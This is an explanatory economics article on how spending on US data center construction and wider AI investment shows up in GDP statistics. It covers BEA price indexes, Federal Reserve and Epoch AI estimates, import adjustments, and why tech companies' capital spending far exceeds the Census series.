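Data center construction was about 0.17 percent of GDP in October 2025. It then grew 94 percent, which added 0.16 percentage points to GDP growth. GDP grew by about 6 percent in current dollars over roughly the same period, so data center construction accounted for nearly 3 percent of that growth, although it is only about 0.3 percent of the economy.

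Data center construction adds to economic growth only while spending on it keeps rising. If spending held at October's pace for another year, its share of the economy would stay near 0.3 percent, but its contribution to growth would fall to zero. A drop to $80 billion would subtract about 0.08 percentage points from growth. Basu, the builders' economist, expects approved projects to keep the boom going for "the next few quarters", Peck reported.

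The level of data center construction spending is easy to confuse with its annual increase. An article in Advisor Perspectives (2025) put spending at $41 billion a year in July 2025, which was 0.13 percent of GDP. It put the increase over the past year at roughly 0.1 percent of GDP, but judging by the figures for 2024, the increase was at most about $14 billion, or less than 0.05 percent.

The difference between a sector's share of GDP and its contribution to GDP growth also explains a widely repeated claim from August 2025. Renaissance Macro Research estimated that AI data centers had contributed more to GDP growth that year than consumer spending had, according to Fortune (2025). Consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP, so data centers could overtake it only as a source of growth, while consumer spending was rising slowly.

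Quarterly GDP reports give growth at an annual rate, which makes short bursts of growth look larger. If data center spending rose steadily between May and September 2026, its third-quarter average was about $21 billion above its second-quarter average. At an annual rate, that increase would have added about a quarter of a percentage point to the third quarter's 6.2 percent growth.

### How the series enters GDP

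BEA uses the Census Bureau's data on the value of construction put in place to estimate investment in buildings, so errors and revisions in the data center series carry over into the national accounts. Since September 25, 2025, BEA has listed data centers separately within office structures (BEA 2025). Its data center line starts in 2020, six years later than the Census series.

The national accounts have no single line for everything that goes into a data center. Servers fall under computers and peripheral equipment, along with office laptops. Software has its own category, and power plants belong with other power structures. Anyone who wants a total has to decide how much of each category to include.

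BEA calculates inflation-adjusted investment by dividing the dollar figures by a price index. For data centers, this index is the equally weighted average of the producer price indexes for industrial buildings and for warehouses. For other offices, it is the producer price index for new office buildings. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) lists no change to the data center index.

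The price index determines how much of the 94 percent increase in spending counts as additional building. Real growth was 88 percent if construction prices rose 3 percent over the year, and 76 percent if they rose 10 percent.

Warehouses and factories are questionable stand-ins for data centers, whose costs are mostly electrical and mechanical. If transformer prices and electricians' wages rise faster than the cost of an ordinary warehouse, BEA's index will understate inflation in data center construction and overstate its real growth. The error for GDP as a whole would be tiny, because data centers would contribute about 0.15 or 0.13 percentage points to real growth, depending on which of the two inflation rates above is used.

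Prices matter more for computers. Epoch AI points out that when chips and servers improve, real investment in computers grows faster than dollar spending, because price indexes count better quality as a lower price. But *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker 2026) reports that computer prices, after falling for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Dollar spending on computers therefore grew faster than real investment in that quarter.

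### Adding the computers

Scaling up the construction figure gives a rough estimate of total investment, including equipment. In Epoch AI's cost breakdown, the facility accounts for $12 billion of every $38 billion. At that ratio, October's $105.2 billion of construction corresponds to total investment of about $330 billion, or 1 percent of GDP. The estimate is rough because companies install most servers after the building work.

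Federal Reserve economists have used the national accounts instead. In *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025) added part of the spending on computers to BEA's figures for data center structures. They estimated the trend in computer investment from 2015 to 2022, extended it, and attributed all computer investment above that trend to data centers. The method leaves out software and equipment that companies assemble for themselves. It would also count a surge in laptop purchases as data center investment.

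Epoch AI uses a similar method, but it extends the trend in computers' share of GDP, then adds Census construction spending and its own estimate of networking equipment. For networking, it takes the global market for data center Ethernet switches, about $36 billion a year in late 2025, and assigns 70 percent to the United States. The US share is about $25 billion, or 0.08 percent of GDP, around half of data center construction spending at the time. Epoch AI then adds Nvidia's InfiniBand switches.

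The extra computer spending seems to come from AI. Epoch AI found that its growth since mid-2023 closely follows both US imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers. But *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) warns that the method gets less reliable as the years used to set the trend get further away, because other changes in computer buying will gradually distort the comparison.

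### A projection from project records

Brandsaas and colleagues also built totals from individual projects in Dodge's records. Planned projects had grown enormously, from about $7 billion a year in 2019–2022 to more than $900 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Many plans come to nothing, so the economists ran 1,000 simulations with these assumptions from past projects:

- Owners abandon a third of planned projects.
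- The others start about 11 months after they enter the records.
- A $1 billion project takes about 19 months to build, with spending spread evenly.

Averaged across the simulations, total investment rose from an annual rate of $60 billion in late 2024 to $180 billion in late 2025 and $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The middle 90 percent of simulations for that quarter ranged from about $240 billion to $450 billion, mainly because a few very large projects went ahead in some simulations but not in others.

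These totals include computers, so they are not forecasts of construction spending. Brandsaas and colleagues compared Dodge's project values with published costs for the largest recent projects and concluded that the values mostly cover equipment as well as buildings. This adds to the concern that listed values inflate the Census Bureau's imputations, though the Bureau may get different values from Dodge.

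Later construction data suggest that the projection was too high, or at least too early. The economists assumed elsewhere in the paper that structures make up 30 percent of data center investment. At that share, $370 billion of investment would include $111 billion of construction, but the Census series averaged only about $67 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Total investment could still have reached $370 billion if companies spent about $300 billion on equipment, but equipment would then have made up more than 80 percent of the total, compared with 68 percent in Epoch AI's breakdown.

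Construction spending came close to the implied level in October, about five months late. Brandsaas and colleagues had warned that shortages of labor, equipment and power could delay projects, which would delay the spending by a similar length of time.

The projections for the end of 2027 depend mostly on plans that companies had yet to make. Investment is about $360 billion a year if companies make new plans at a quarter of their 2024–2025 pace, and about $930 billion if they make them at twice that pace. In the low case, investment is still around 1 percent of GDP, but it subtracts almost 0.2 percentage points from growth in 2027 because it is lower than in 2026.

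### Imports

When a company buys $100 million of imported servers, investment and imports both rise by $100 million. The Bureau of Economic Analysis subtracts imports when it calculates GDP, because GDP measures only production in the United States. The purchase therefore adds nothing to GDP, but the later work of installing and running the servers adds to it.

Brandsaas and colleagues made a rough adjustment for imports by treating all construction as domestic and assuming that 80 percent of the equipment comes from abroad. With structures at 30 percent of data center investment, this makes 44 percent of the total domestic. The adjustment reduces their estimate of data centers' contribution to GDP growth in 2025 from 0.41 percentage points to 0.18.

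The domestic share is probably too high, because construction also uses imported equipment. AI-related products made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025, according to research by the Minneapolis Fed economist Michael Waugh in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). About half were computer hardware, and the rest included electrical equipment and cooling systems. If a quarter of construction spending went to imports, for example, the 0.16 points from the Census series would fall to 0.12.

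Soto and colleagues, also at the Federal Reserve, included more categories: software, computers, data center construction and power facilities. They then subtracted only a portion of net imports of computers and parts, because households buy some of those imports. They based that portion on the split between capital goods and consumer goods in overall trade.

Axios reported estimates that the AI buildout contributed 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, when GDP grew at a 2.1 percent annual rate. Without the subtraction for imports, the contribution would have been 1.18 points. In the previous quarter, imports reduced the contribution from 0.75 points to 0.14. BEA has since raised its estimate of first-quarter growth to 2.5 percent (*GDP Price Index*, 2026), so the comparison with 2.1 percent growth is slightly out of date.

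Timing may explain part of the swing between those quarters. If servers arrive in December and a company installs them in February, the imports count toward one quarter and the investment toward the next. GDP accounts for this by counting the servers as inventory until they are installed, but the four categories in the estimate don't include inventories.

Imports continued to reduce AI investment's net contribution to GDP growth later in 2026. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports a first estimate that investment in information processing equipment grew at a 37.4 percent annual rate that quarter. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton called the net contribution of AI investment "more modest" because companies had bought so much of the equipment abroad.

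### The dispute over how much AI investment matters

Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that without data centers and information processing technology, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune. At the low end, an economist quoted in Fortune (2026) attributed 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5 percent average growth in the first three quarters of 2025 to AI-related sectors.

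Much of the difference between estimates comes from what each includes and which period it covers. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), a St. Louis Fed analysis of the first nine months of 2025, includes research and development along with software, information processing equipment and data centers, and finds a significant contribution. A July commentary (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) describes a contribution of one percentage point as in line with recent St. Louis Fed findings. Its own figure comes from the projected increase in five technology companies' capital spending.

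| Estimate | Period | What it includes | Points of GDP growth before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census data center series | Year to October 2026 | Construction | 0.16 | Somewhat lower |
| Brandsaas and colleagues | 2025 | Construction and equipment | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Construction, computers, software and power | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Construction, computers, software and power | 1.18 | 0.73 |
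| Advisor Perspectives | 2026 | Five companies' capital spending | About 1 | No adjustment |

Soto and colleagues' figures show inflation-adjusted growth at an annual rate, while the others are in current dollars. The broader estimates also include investment that has little to do with AI, such as ordinary business software and power lines for factories. Data center construction is a small part of all of them. In Soto and colleagues' estimates, software and computers contributed the most.

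Furman's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the AI boom. It removes investment in imported servers but still subtracts the imports, which makes the rest of the economy look weaker than it was. In the $100 million example, GDP without AI would appear $100 million lower, even though the purchase added nothing to GDP.

Some of the workers, materials and credit used to build data centers would otherwise have gone to other uses. Baker argues that AI is drawing real resources away from other investment, and notes that real spending on other types of equipment has barely risen in two years. The Minneapolis Fed found that private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, which is consistent with AI replacing other investment but doesn't prove it.

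The accounting can also miss some of the boom's support for growth. Baker thinks higher-income households are spending more because of stock market gains, which he links to AI. None of the estimates in the table include that spending, so the contribution figures are neither an upper nor a lower limit on AI's effect on the economy. The estimates after imports are a better guide to its direct effect than Furman's 0.1 percent, but estimating what growth would have been without the boom would require a model of the whole economy.

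### Why company spending is so much larger

Large technology companies report far more capital spending than the Census series shows. Advisor Perspectives put the 2026 total for firms such as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at almost $700 billion, $300 billion more than in 2025. If data center construction stayed at October's rate through December, the work done in 2026 would total about $80 billion, roughly a ninth of those firms' capital spending.

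Servers explain most of the difference, but company figures also cover land, networking equipment and projects abroad. They also include some spending unrelated to data centers. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, since the company also owns a large delivery network.

A rough calculation accounts for much of the gap. Epoch AI uses 70 percent as the approximate US share of this kind of spending, which leaves about $490 billion. If a little under a third of that went into facilities, as in Epoch AI's cost breakdown, the companies would be spending about $155 billion on them, still nearly twice the Census total. Part of the remainder could be spending on Amazon's warehouses, on land, and on generators that owners don't report as construction. Companies also buy new chips for buildings they have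 already finished, so less than a third of current spending goes into facilities.

Leasing has the opposite effect. When a developer builds a data center and rents it to Microsoft, the Census Bureau counts the construction, but the building may never appear in Microsoft's capital spending. Soto and colleagues expect company figures to exclude more of the buildout as leasing spreads. The timing also differs, because capital spending can jump in a quarter when a large shipment of chips arrives, even if construction hasn't increased.
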